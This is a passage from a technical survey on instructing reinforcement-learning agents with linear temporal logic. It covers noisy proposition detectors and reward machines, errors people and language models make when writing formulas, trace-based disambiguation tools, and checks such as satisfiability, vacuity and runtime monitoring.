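where the sum covers every state q and set of propositions σ that together lead to q′. If the sensor reports a key on the 25 × 50 grid, 7% of the probability moves from q₀ to q₁ and 93% stays in q₀. The policy receives these probabilities as input, so it can learn to look for better evidence before going to the door.

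The office-grid paper uses this update in a method that also learns the reward machine from noisy labels. Its agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than recurrent networks without a reward machine. But the method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

The update also treats each observation as independent evidence, which can make its probabilities badly wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that must deliver gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. The robot assigns one square a 30% chance of containing gold. After it digs there twice, the update gives a probability of 1 − 0.7² = 51% that it has gold, and after k digs, 1 − 0.7^k. But the square either contains gold or doesn't, so the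 probability should stay at 30% however many times the robot digs.

The same update can also give too low a probability. If the key sensor's errors are independent from one step to the next, two reports in a row on the same square make it 89% likely that the key is there, but the update gives only 1 − 0.93² ≈ 14%. If the sensor always misreads the same squares, the second report adds no information and the correct probability is still 7%. To track the automaton well, the agent therefore needs to know how errors at different steps are related, as well as the error rate per step.

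Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the automaton. The simplest keeps a single state and assumes the most likely label is correct. The second uses the update above. The third predicts the belief directly from the agent's history, usually with a recurrent network, which can learn that repeated observations are related. In the mining task, a simple rule accounts for this by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs at a square.

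| Task | Single state | Independent updates | Belief from the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver gold | digs up pyrite nearby and takes it to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same squares | digs at several different squares |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Finish the kitchen chores, then leave | does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | does about as well as with true labels |

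The driving agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". In the kitchen task, each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, and the agent can't check from outside the kitchen. If the agent treats every step as a new 1/3 chance, it is 98% sure after ten steps that a given chore is done, although nothing has changed. The single-state agent did well here by luck. It assumed that no chore was done, which was often false but gave it a reason to go in and look.

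In a fourth task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. All three methods learned to do this, even though only the history-based one tracked the automaton accurately on random test runs. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which the car starts to count as touching a pillar, and the car could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer.

In all four tasks, agents using the history-based belief performed about as well as agents given true labels. Recurrent agents that ignored the automaton made little progress. The agents didn't need true labels once trained, but they received true rewards during training. For the three tasks with neural networks, the researchers also collected 2,000 episodes labelled with the true propositions and automaton states (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps per task).

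The main drawback of the history-based method is that it predicts the states of one particular automaton. A new formula's automaton has different states, so the network would have to be retrained, and the agent could no longer follow unseen formulas zero-shot. A detector for "key", by contrast, works with any formula that mentions keys.

### General-purpose vision models as detectors

An existing model that can interpret images can serve as such a detector. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They showed it pictures of the driving task and asked for the colour of the square the agent was on. Without any training for the task, GPT-4o was nearly as useful for tracking the automaton as a detector trained on labelled data.

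The researchers measured how much probability each method gave to the true automaton state on 100 randomly generated runs. They did not report how often GPT-4o was wrong or use it to train an agent, so the results don't show whether its error rate is close to one false report in 100,000 steps. The pictures were also simple coloured grids. Newer models are probably more accurate, but no model can read a traffic light that is outside the picture.

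Li and colleagues prove that hiding the true labels doesn't lower the best reward an agent can achieve if it can observe the full state of the environment, since it can in principle work the labels out. Hiding them can lower that reward when part of the state is also hidden. Better image recognition therefore may not be enough, because the agent may also have to move to observe what it needs.

### Learning the detector from success and failure

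*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector without labelled images. This is a form of symbol grounding, which links raw observations to propositions. The agent receives images, a formula and a reward, which is 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it irreversibly violates it, and 0 otherwise. It learns the detector and a policy for many formulas from the same experience.

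The detector learns through a neural reward machine, a version of the automaton that accepts probabilities as input. The formula determines its transitions and rewards, so only the detector has to learn. Take the formula ¬nail U (key ∧ (¬nail U door)), and suppose the untrained detector assigns these probabilities to two images in a row:

| Image | key | door | nail |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
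| second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

After the first image, the machine is in q₁ with probability 0.6, in q₀ with probability 0.3 and in the dead state with probability 0.1. It completes the task after the second image only if it reads "key" and then "door", which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the agent then receives a reward of 1, the prediction of 0.3 was too low, so training raises the probability of "key" for the first image and "door" for the second. The error signal passes back through the machine to every earlier image, so one reward at the end can correct the labels of a whole episode.

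The method saves episodes that ended with a nonzero reward. It also saves episodes where the detector's labels made the formula true or false but the reward stayed at 0, since at least one of those labels must be wrong.

When the agent acts, it uses only the most likely proposition rather than the full set of probabilities. It updates the formula by progression and passes the result to a policy based on LTL2Action. This is the single-state approach, so a wrong label can persist, as it did for the driving agent.

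Pannacci and colleagues also assume that exactly one proposition is true at each step, so detection means choosing one class from a fixed list. An empty square then needs a "nothing here" class. They point out that the assumption loses no generality, because any combination of propositions can be treated as one class. But the number of classes doubles with each added proposition, so 5 propositions need 32 classes and 20 need more than a million.

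### How close the learned detector came to true labels

The experiments used a 7 × 7 grid, where each of five kinds of object, such as eggs, pickaxes and lava, occupied two squares, and a version of FlatWorld in which the coloured regions don't overlap. The researchers trained on a fixed set of 10,000 formulas and compared their agent with one that had true labels and with the composed networks of Kuo and colleagues, which also work without labels. The table shows average total reward over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

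| Tasks | Learned detector | Kuo and colleagues | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered goals: as in training | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Longer | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| More in parallel | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Grid, one object to avoid throughout: as in training | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| Longer | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| More in parallel | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |
| FlatWorld, ordered goals: as in training | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
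| Longer | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| More in parallel | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, one colour to avoid throughout: as in training | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

On the grid, the detector's accuracy levelled off within the first million of about 20 million training steps. The detector learned faster on the avoidance tasks because a violation also produces a reward signal, while ordered goals give no signal until the agent has completed all of them.

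In FlatWorld, every agent, including the one given true labels, failed the avoidance tasks. The detector still reached over 95% accuracy on these tasks, so the difficulty was in learning the policy.

The detector was also more than 95% accurate on FlatWorld's ordered tasks. If 5% of its labels were wrong at random, 20 steps would have a 64% chance of including at least one error, yet the agent almost never failed on tasks like those in training. The errors probably clustered at the edges of the regions, where Pannacci and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the agent was inside. An agent that gets no credit at the edge can keep moving inward, much as the robot car could drive closer to a pillar.

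These images are far easier to interpret than a camera feed. Each object always has the same icon, and the picture shifts to keep the agent's grid square in the centre, so the detector only has to recognize a few icons in one place. Pannacci and colleagues leave noisy images and propositions about anything other than the agent's location to future work.

### Right rewards, wrong labels

A detector can predict every reward correctly and still mislabel objects. If the only training formula is F key ∧ F door, a detector that calls every key a door and every door a key will predict the right reward in every episode, because swapping the two doesn't change the formula's meaning. If the person then asks for F key, the agent goes to the door and records a success. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts.

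Training on more formulas helps to rule out wrong labellings. If training also includes F key, an episode in which the agent visits only the door earns 0, but the swapped detector predicts 1. A wrong labelling survives training only if it predicts the right reward for every training formula on the traces the agent produces. Earlier work on neural reward machines used more frequent rewards to reduce shortcuts. Pannacci and colleagues rely on the variety of their formulas instead, and the detector's high accuracy suggests that this worked in their two worlds.

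Adding formulas doesn't help the agent tell apart two features that always occur together. If every key in training lies on a blue tile, "blue tile" predicts the rewards as well as "key" does under any formula. If the agent learns to detect blue tiles instead of keys, the mistake appears only when it finds a key somewhere else. The tests by Pannacci and colleagues couldn't reveal such a mistake because they changed the formulas but kept the same kinds of images. The agent also may not learn to recognize a proposition that never appears in a training formula, since no reward depends on recognizing it.

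The detector also learns any errors in the reward. In these experiments, the simulator used the true labels to decide when the agent had succeeded, but on a real robot, a person or another program would have to decide. If they count "close to the key" as success, the detector will learn that "key" means "close to the key".

### Propositions the agent has never met

To handle a new proposition, an agent must recognize when it is true and know how to make it true. Most LTL agents, such as LTL2Action, have a fixed vocabulary, so an agent that can reach red and green zones still cannot interpret "orange".

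PlatoLTL, by Cloete and colleagues, builds propositions from predicates with parameters. Instead of separate propositions for red and green, it has one predicate, at(r, g, b), whose parameters are the amounts of red, green and blue. Other predicates include pos(x, y, z), for being at a position, and has(r, g, b), for holding a cube of a given colour. A predicate with fixed parameter values is an ordinary proposition, so the formula is still LTL and the usual automata still work.

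LTL agents normally store one learned vector for each proposition. PlatoLTL instead has a small neural network for each predicate, which computes the vector from the predicate's parameters, such as colour. Similar colours therefore tend to get similar vectors, and an agent that has trained with red and yellow zones has a good starting point for orange ones.

One alternative is to divide the parameters into bins and treat each bin as a proposition, but 10 levels each of red, green and blue give 1,000 propositions, which the agent has to learn separately. Another is to add the parameters to the agent's observations, but then the policy has to learn which numbers belong to which part of the formula.

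The researchers tested these approaches with StructLTL as the underlying method and averaged the results over ten training runs. With PlatoLTL's networks, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded on finite tasks 94.9% to 99.7% of the time. These tasks included visiting 12 zones in order, although ordered sequences in training had at most two steps. On one of the robot's tasks, the version with bins succeeded 3% of the time, while PlatoLTL succeeded about 95% of the time. Bins were most competitive on a grid, where each bin matched a square.

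The robot-arm results are weaker evidence about new parameters, because PlatoLTL succeeded there only with reward shaping, which the alternatives didn't receive.

PlatoLTL can therefore follow new formulas and handle new values of familiar parameters, but not new predicates. An agent trained with the predicates `at` and `has` can go to a zone of an unfamiliar colour, but it can't carry out "fold the towel". Cloete and colleagues state that training must include every predicate the agent will need. The method also helps only if the parameters carry useful information about the task. If the predicate were `object(n)`, with arbitrary numbers for a key, a towel and a cup, knowing how to handle objects 3 and 5 would not help the agent handle object 4.

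GenZ-LTL handles new propositions in another way. If the agent senses a new colour in the same way as the others, GenZ-LTL's simplified observations resemble those the policy was trained on. But as in the warehouse tests, this simplification doesn't work for the robots that Cloete and colleagues used. For example, there is no obvious way to merge "holding the red cube" and "at this position" into one distance reading.

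PlatoLTL still assumes a perfect labelling function. In the simulator, one function checks at(r, g, b) for any colour by comparing it with the colour of the zone, so it can already detect new colour propositions. A real robot would have to estimate whether it is holding the right cube. Errors in the distances used for reward shaping would only make the guidance worse, but errors in the labels would change which runs count as successes. Cloete and colleagues suggest training one classifier per predicate that takes the parameters as input, so a robot wouldn't need a separate detector for every colour and position.

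## Do people and language models write the formula they mean?

If the formula is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task even with a perfect detector. A misplaced bracket can change which traces satisfy a formula. Each row of this table shows two formulas that people easily confuse and a trace that satisfies only one of them.

| Formula | Lookalike | Trace | Formula | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
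| F(key ∧ F door): the key, then the door | F key ∧ F door: both, in any order | {door}, {key}, then ∅ forever | false | true |
| G(key → F door): the door follows every visit to the key | G key → F door: if the agent is always at the key, it reaches the door | {key}, then ∅ forever | false | true |
| ¬door U key: no door before the key, and the agent reaches the key | (¬door U key) ∨ G ¬door: no door before the key, which the agent may never reach | ∅ forever | false | true |

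In every row the lookalike is the weaker formula, so an agent trained on it can do less than the left-hand formula requires. The second row is the worst case because G key is false as soon as the agent stands anywhere other than on a key, which makes G key → F door true. An agent that starts on an empty square therefore satisfies the formula before it moves.

The third pair can also cause trouble in the other direction. "Don't go to the door until you have the key" does not require anyone to fetch the key, but ¬door U key does. Logicians call the weaker reading "weak until".

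### How often trained people misread the operators

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied such mistakes in four rounds of surveys. Two of the researchers had attended a robotics talk whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In the first round, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, which produced a list of suspected misconceptions. The later rounds tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. The table shows how often their translations were wrong.

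| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing a formula was about twice as error-prone as reading one, and a person who instructs an agent has to write.

About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, took U to mean "weak until". When participants wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out a G. In the grid, this would mean writing ¬nail for "never step on a nail", but ¬nail rules out a nail only at the first step.

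Another mistake concerns F. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, some participants answered

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

The trace {red}, ∅, {red}, ∅, ∅, … satisfies this formula although the light comes on twice, because the second time is enough to satisfy F. The two formal methods researchers and 15 students who made this mistake seem to have assumed that F refers to the first time. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which has the same form as the earlier formula for visiting a petrol station exactly once. Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025) use the same pair of formulas to introduce their teaching software in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*.

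Even the paper on misconceptions wrongly describes (G red) U ¬red, a formula that several students wrote, as impossible to satisfy. The formula is true whenever the red light is off at the first step, because U is then satisfied immediately.

English names for the operators don't solve the problem. The second-round students used software that writes X as "after", and some put it between two clauses, as in "red after not red". The software accepted this as a formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for the following course, and the change seems to have helped.

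Most of the participants came from one university course, and they worked on short formulas without software to check what their answers meant. Such software might catch some of these mistakes, but longer formulas would probably produce more.

### Can people check a robot's rules?

People who write formulas badly might still recognize a bad one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* (short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"), tested this with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL whose basic statements compare numbers, such as "speed is below 2", and whose operators have time limits.

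The 62 participants included novices and people trained in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. They saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for a robot. They had to say whether every plan that follows the rules wins, some plan that follows them can lose, or no plan can follow them. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60.

On average, they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

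Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Accepting an invalid specification is the more dangerous error in a safety check. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28), and the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Some cases showed the rules as English text or a decision tree instead of a formula. Participants tended to prefer the text, but neither format made them significantly more accurate.

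In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether drawing example paths helps people check a robot's rules. Their 55 participants judged whether the rules guaranteed that the robot would reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. A control group answered without having to draw anything. A second group had to draw three winning paths that followed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, and software told them whether each path followed the rules.

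| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and neither is the effect of formal background. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The earlier study's 45% isn't directly comparable because that study had three possible answers.

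The drawings help explain why the extra work achieved so little. When a specification was invalid, participants who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn paths that followed the rules. They had understood the constraints but chosen examples in which the robot won, and three winning paths don't prove that no losing path exists. One participant described the better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

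### What language models get right and wrong

A language model can write the formula instead, and translation systems often split the job into steps. Lang2LTL, a 2023 system for robot navigation, first finds the phrases that refer to places, matches them to known landmarks, and replaces them with placeholders, so "get the key, then go to the door" becomes "get A, then go to B". A language model translates this pattern into a formula such as F(A ∧ F B), and the system puts the landmarks back. The translator can reuse the pattern for other objects, such as a cookie and a window.

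Another 2023 system, nl2spec, shows the user which fragment of the sentence produced which part of the formula. The user can correct one fragment and have the model rebuild the formula.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tests these steps separately. It found that established systems depended on someone inserting the placeholders correctly beforehand and could not accurately match phrases to propositions. Its test sentences come from only 43 patterns, so a good score wouldn't prove that a system can handle free-form English.

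Results also depend on what counts as success. If the intended formula is F(key ∧ F door), then F key ∧ F door is wrong, even though it is valid syntax and uses most of the same symbols. G ¬nail and ¬F nail mean the same thing despite looking different. The relevant test is logical equivalence, which requires both formulas to be true on exactly the same traces, and a program can check this. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models write syntactically valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but it found no study in which they got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks.

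Two formulas must use the same propositions before their meanings can be compared, so Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, gave the models a fixed list of propositions with each sentence. Some of the sentences came from the work of Greenman and colleagues. The models again did better on syntax than on meaning. More detailed prompts generally helped, and asking for Python code that builds the formula improved the results substantially. They also tested the models on 56 security requirements without supplying propositions. Choosing the right propositions mattered more there, but the most common error was still a temporal operator that covered too much or too little of the sentence, as in G key → F door.

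Results for unfamiliar vocabularies are much worse. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested systems on requirements whose propositions were specific to a given context. After seeing five examples, GPT-4o wrote valid syntax 78.2% of the time but an equivalent formula only 14.7% of the time. It often invented propositions or used names that didn't match the context. Lang2LTL's equivalence rate was 2.1%, because it was built for simple sequences of goals. The purpose-built NeuroNL2LTL system reached 27.8%.

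*NeuroNL2LTL* attributes translation errors to the propositions, while *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) attributes them to the logic. In the second paper's test on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, GPT-4o produced 49 correct formulas (44%). The model extracted propositions well but often got the timing wrong, for example by requiring an output to change at the moment the system enters a mode. The two results are compatible, since a model can find the right phrases in a sentence and still fail to match them to a prescribed list of propositions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are not estimates for current models.

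*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5 mini, partly to see whether larger models are accurate enough to justify their cost. But with only 15 requirements, one formula changes a model's score by almost 7 percentage points, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The length of an English sentence is a poor guide to the risk of writing the wrong formula for it. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formula size, the nesting depth of temporal operators, and the number of automaton states increased. Sentence length had a less consistent effect. For example, the two-word phrase "exactly once" needs a formula with three nested temporal operators.

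Some failures result from flaws in the benchmark. *LTLGuard* (2026), which tests small models, found a requirement in nl2spec's "hard" set that isn't comprehensible English, even when read next to its reference formula. Other sentences are clear but omit details, such as whether the agent may touch the door before it gets the key, so even a perfect translator would have to guess or ask.

### Asking about traces

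One way to ask people whether a formula is the one they meant is to translate it back into English. This would probably expose the mistake in G key → F door, because "if the agent is always at the key, it eventually reaches the door" sounds odd. It works poorly for U, because "the agent is not at the door until it is at the key" sounds right both to people who expect the agent to fetch the key and to people who don't. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study also did no better with English text than with formulas, although that text followed the formulas closely and a freer paraphrase might be clearer.

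Example traces avoid the operators altogether. Suppose a language model offers three translations of "get the key, then go to the door". The program looks for episodes on which they disagree:

| Episode | F key ∧ F door | F(key ∧ X F door) | (¬door U key) ∧ F(key ∧ X F door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {door}, {key} | true | false | false |
| {door}, {key}, {door} | true | true | false |

A person who accepts the first episode wants the first formula. One who rejects it but accepts the second wants the middle formula, and one who rejects both wants the last. Two answers are enough to identify the right formula without the person having to read any of them. The answers also determine how to treat an early visit to the door, which the sentence left open.

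The program can find such episodes by running the automata for two formulas side by side and searching for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the person doesn't have to choose between them.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK on this idea. It usually starts with about four candidates and shows the user two traces at a time. A candidate drops out after disagreeing with the user twice, so one careless click doesn't eliminate it. The last candidate must match at least one trace that the user accepted, since otherwise it could win only because the user rejected everything else. If no candidate survives, the user learns that either all the translations were wrong or their own answers were inconsistent.

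In the LTL study, PICK enabled novices to do as well as participants with relevant training. This is encouraging, but that standard is fairly low if trained people write the wrong formula as often as they did in the earlier surveys.

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) chose traces that are both simple and distinguishing. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, their system translated 1.57 times as accurately as existing methods and reduced manual checking by a factor of up to 10.83.

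Example behaviour can also help people who write their own formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which formalizes dangerous driving situations, reports that a tool for generating examples from a formula was useful even to the logicians who wrote the formulas.

### When the right formula is not among the candidates

Distinguishing traces reveal an error only if the candidate translations differ on it. If every translation of "exactly once" is F(red ∧ X G ¬red), no trace distinguishes them, so the program can't generate a question. Prasad and colleagues suggest adding variants based on known misconceptions, so that the list includes a formula with the opposite reading.

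Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further and list every formula up to a certain size. Their program keeps the formulas that agree with all the answers so far, picks two, and asks about a trace that satisfies only one of them. They tested it on 36 target formulas, some of them in small grids where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal.

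When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. It needed an average of 16.2 answers when questions could use any trace, and 12.5 when they could use only traces that were possible in a given environment. In the second case, the formula was equivalent to the target in that environment, but not necessarily in others. For example, if a lock in a grid prevents early visits to the door, the program can't determine whether the person would allow them, so its formula might be wrong for a grid without the lock.

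Roy and Huang also tried a version that compared only three rival formulas at a time, which saved a few questions but often stopped too soon. In the environments, it returned a wrong formula in 135 runs. Randomly chosen test traces missed most of these errors. Sixty traces exposed only 3 of them, and 300 exposed 21.

An exhaustive list quickly becomes too long as formulas grow. The largest targets had seven parts, counting each operator and proposition as one part and ¬nail as a single proposition. The running example, F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail, has nine. A single search through formulas of up to nine parts generated 31.4 million formulas in 70 seconds. A language model's short list is more practical for long formulas, but it may not contain the right one.

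The program can also ask for hints in English, such as what was missing from an episode. Correct hints reduced the number of answers it needed by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no lasting harm when they only changed the order in which the program compared formulas. When wrong hints excluded formulas from the search, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reason for preferring advice to constraints applies here too, because the program can recover from a wrong hint only if the hint hasn't excluded the correct formula.

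### When the answers are wrong

The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the target formula and, unlike a person, never made a mistake. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *Choose, Don't Label* that examples labelled by users are often error-prone and may not capture what the users want. They propose asking users multiple-choice questions about a program's behaviour instead.

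In Roy and Huang's method, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the right formula. If a person has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each trace, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 answers is 1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%. PICK discards a formula only after two disagreements, which would reduce the chance of losing the right one to about 19%. PICK also lets users change earlier answers.

Language models can judge the traces instead of people. In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), two panels of models vote on whether each trace fits the English description, and the system revises the formula based on the votes. This saves people time, but the models may misinterpret the description in the same way the translator did, which is why Prasad and colleagues insist on a human judge. The panels also have only the description to judge by, so they can't detect requirements the person forgot to write down.

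Traces may help language models more when included in the original instruction. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024), a language model received a description either alone or with example traces. With the traces, it wrote better formulas for 10 inputs and equally good ones for 3.

Neither kind of judge can object to something the traces don't show. If the person forgets to mention nails, the candidates will probably leave them out too, and nothing will prompt the program to generate an episode such as {key}, {nail}, {door}. PICK lets users add their own examples, but they have to think of the nail first. If the robot's detector mistakes a leaf for a key, the trace will still show "key", and the person will approve it.

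## What can be checked with a formula that cannot be checked with a sentence?

A common argument for instructing agents in LTL is that its formulas are exact. Vaezipoor and colleagues list "unambiguous semantics" among the advantages of formal languages, and Guo and colleagues say much the same about LTL. Jackermeier and colleagues consider this exactness especially valuable in safety-critical settings. It also helps in training, because a program can generate millions of formulas and compute the reward for each, whereas someone has to supply the reward functions for English instructions.

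It is a further step to say that exactness lets people check whether a trained agent does what they asked. That argument needs four premises:

1. Every trace makes the formula true or false.
2. The trace correctly reports what happened.
3. The formula says what its author meant.
4. What a check finds on finitely many runs carries over to deployment.

The definition of LTL guarantees the first premise, once someone has chosen between finite and infinite traces. But some of the exactness comes from moving the vagueness into the propositions. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that must warmly greet customers before any further conversation. A formula fixes what "before" means, but someone still has to decide what counts as warm. The best reply is that this is a smaller question, because a person or a model can judge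 one message at a time, and a developer can measure how often those judgements are right.

The second premise fails whenever a detector mistakes a leaf for a key. Anyone who applies the English rule also has to recognize keys, so sentences share this weakness. The third premise often fails too, because people and language models write formulas that don't mean what they intended. However, a program can search a formula for certain mistakes, which it can't do with a sentence.

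The fourth premise is the weakest, because no finite test can prove G ¬nail and Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a general learning guarantee for such formulas. A tester can still aim for a weaker result, such as a limit on how often the agent steps on a nail in runs of a given length.

### Checks on the formula alone

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. To test this, a program builds the formula's Büchi automaton and looks for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state. If there is none, no trace satisfies the formula. *ARSENAL* (2014), a system that translates English requirements into logic, uses this test to warn users about contradictions.

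Suppose one person tells the agent not to visit the door before the key, and another tells it not to visit the key before the door:

(¬door U key) ∧ (¬key U door).

This specification is satisfiable, but only if the agent first reaches the key and the door at the same step, and no square in the grid holds both. If someone adds this fact as G ¬(key ∧ door), the program reports a contradiction. The test therefore finds conflicts with the environment only if someone adds a description of the environment.

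Some conflicts involve more than two rules. *LTLGuard* gives the example of "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. For some rewordings of the second requirement, the language model wrote a wrong formula that was also unsatisfiable, so the satisfiability test would still have prompted someone to look at it. For others, it translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or", which made the formula satisfiable, so the test would have missed the conflict.

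Testing the formula's negation is also useful. If the negation is unsatisfiable, every trace satisfies the original formula, so the formula places no constraint on the agent. F key ∨ G ¬key is one such formula.

As the previous section described, a program can also check whether two formulas are equivalent. For example, an earlier section replaced F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail with

¬nail U (key ∧ (¬nail U door)),

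so that the agent could earn its reward at the door. A program would find that these are not equivalent. The trace {key}, {door}, {nail} satisfies only the second formula, as does a visit to a single square with both a key and a door. Neither can happen in the grid if the episode ends at the door, so the replacement is safe there, and the person knows exactly which assumptions it depends on.

English has no comparable procedure. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, needed pairs of safety policies with the same meaning. Three annotators compared each pair on six points, such as the strength of the obligation and the list of exceptions. A pair counted as equivalent only if none of them found a difference on any point. This careful comparison takes longer as policies grow, and it still relies on human judgement.

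A formula can also be vacuously true. G(key → F door) requires the agent to visit the door after every visit to the key, so an agent that never visits the key satisfies it. In *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements*, Vuotto (2018) treats this as a follow-up to satisfiability, asking whether the requirements are satisfiable "in a meaningful way".

*Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) describes one way to check this without a model of the system. For the key-and-door rule, the program also checks whether the full set of rules allows some trace with F key and some trace with F G ¬door. If the only key lies on a nail, G ¬nail excludes the first kind of trace, so the key-and-door rule never applies. If the other rules already force the agent to keep returning to the door, they exclude the second kind, and the key-and-door rule adds nothing.

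These tests don't settle every case. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that researchers usually define vacuity relative to a particular system, and that its meaning for a formula alone is less clear. A simple precaution during testing is to count the runs in which the agent touches the key.

### Monitoring a run

A monitor reads the trace while the agent acts. After each step, its verdict is "true" if the trace so far is a good prefix (every continuation satisfies the formula), "false" if it is a bad prefix (no continuation satisfies it), and "undecided" otherwise. The table shows the verdicts for one run under three formulas. In this run, the episode continues after the agent reaches the door.

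| The agent's square | F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail | ¬nail U (key ∧ (¬nail U door)) | G F green |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| key | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| door | undecided | true | undecided |
| green | undecided | true | undecided |
| nail | false | true | undecided |

No finite run can settle whether G F green ("visit green infinitely often") is true, because the formula is true if the agent stays on green forever afterward and false if it never visits green again. A monitor can count the visits, but a definite verdict requires a deadline. For example, a finite run can show that "never go more than 50 steps without visiting green" is false, though it cannot show that it is true.

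Alamdari and colleagues motivate their monitors with the rule that if a valid invoice arrives, the company must eventually pay it. This rule, G(invoice → F paid), has the same problem. It stays undecided forever because the company can always pay later and another invoice can always arrive. An auditor with a completed log can instead use finite-trace rules, under which an invoice still unpaid at the end is a violation. The rule needs a due date to catch late payments while the business is running.

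Alamdari and colleagues' monitor, TRAC, works by progression. It reports a violation when the remaining formula becomes false, along with the steps that led to the violation. Because TRAC keeps each rule separate, it can report which rule the agent broke, and users can add rules without rebuilding an automaton. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct, TRAC never gives a wrong "true" or "false".

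A monitor that works by formula progression can give no verdict even when the outcome is already settled. For example, F key ∧ G ¬key is impossible to satisfy, but on an empty square it progresses to itself, so the monitor reports a violation only if the agent touches the key. A satisfiability test before the run would catch the contradiction.

Some rules need a more expressive language than LTL. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, a limit on the rate of false alarms within a moving time window requires arithmetic that ordinary temporal logic lacks but other monitoring languages have.

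Monitors also depend on what the log contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded runs from security benchmarks through formal monitors, partly to find out whether the recordings contain enough information to test rules that span several steps. If a log doesn't show whether a manager approved a payment, no formula can establish that the approval came before the payment.

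### From runs to a policy

A clean run doesn't show that the next one will be clean, but many clean runs limit how often the agent can fail. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

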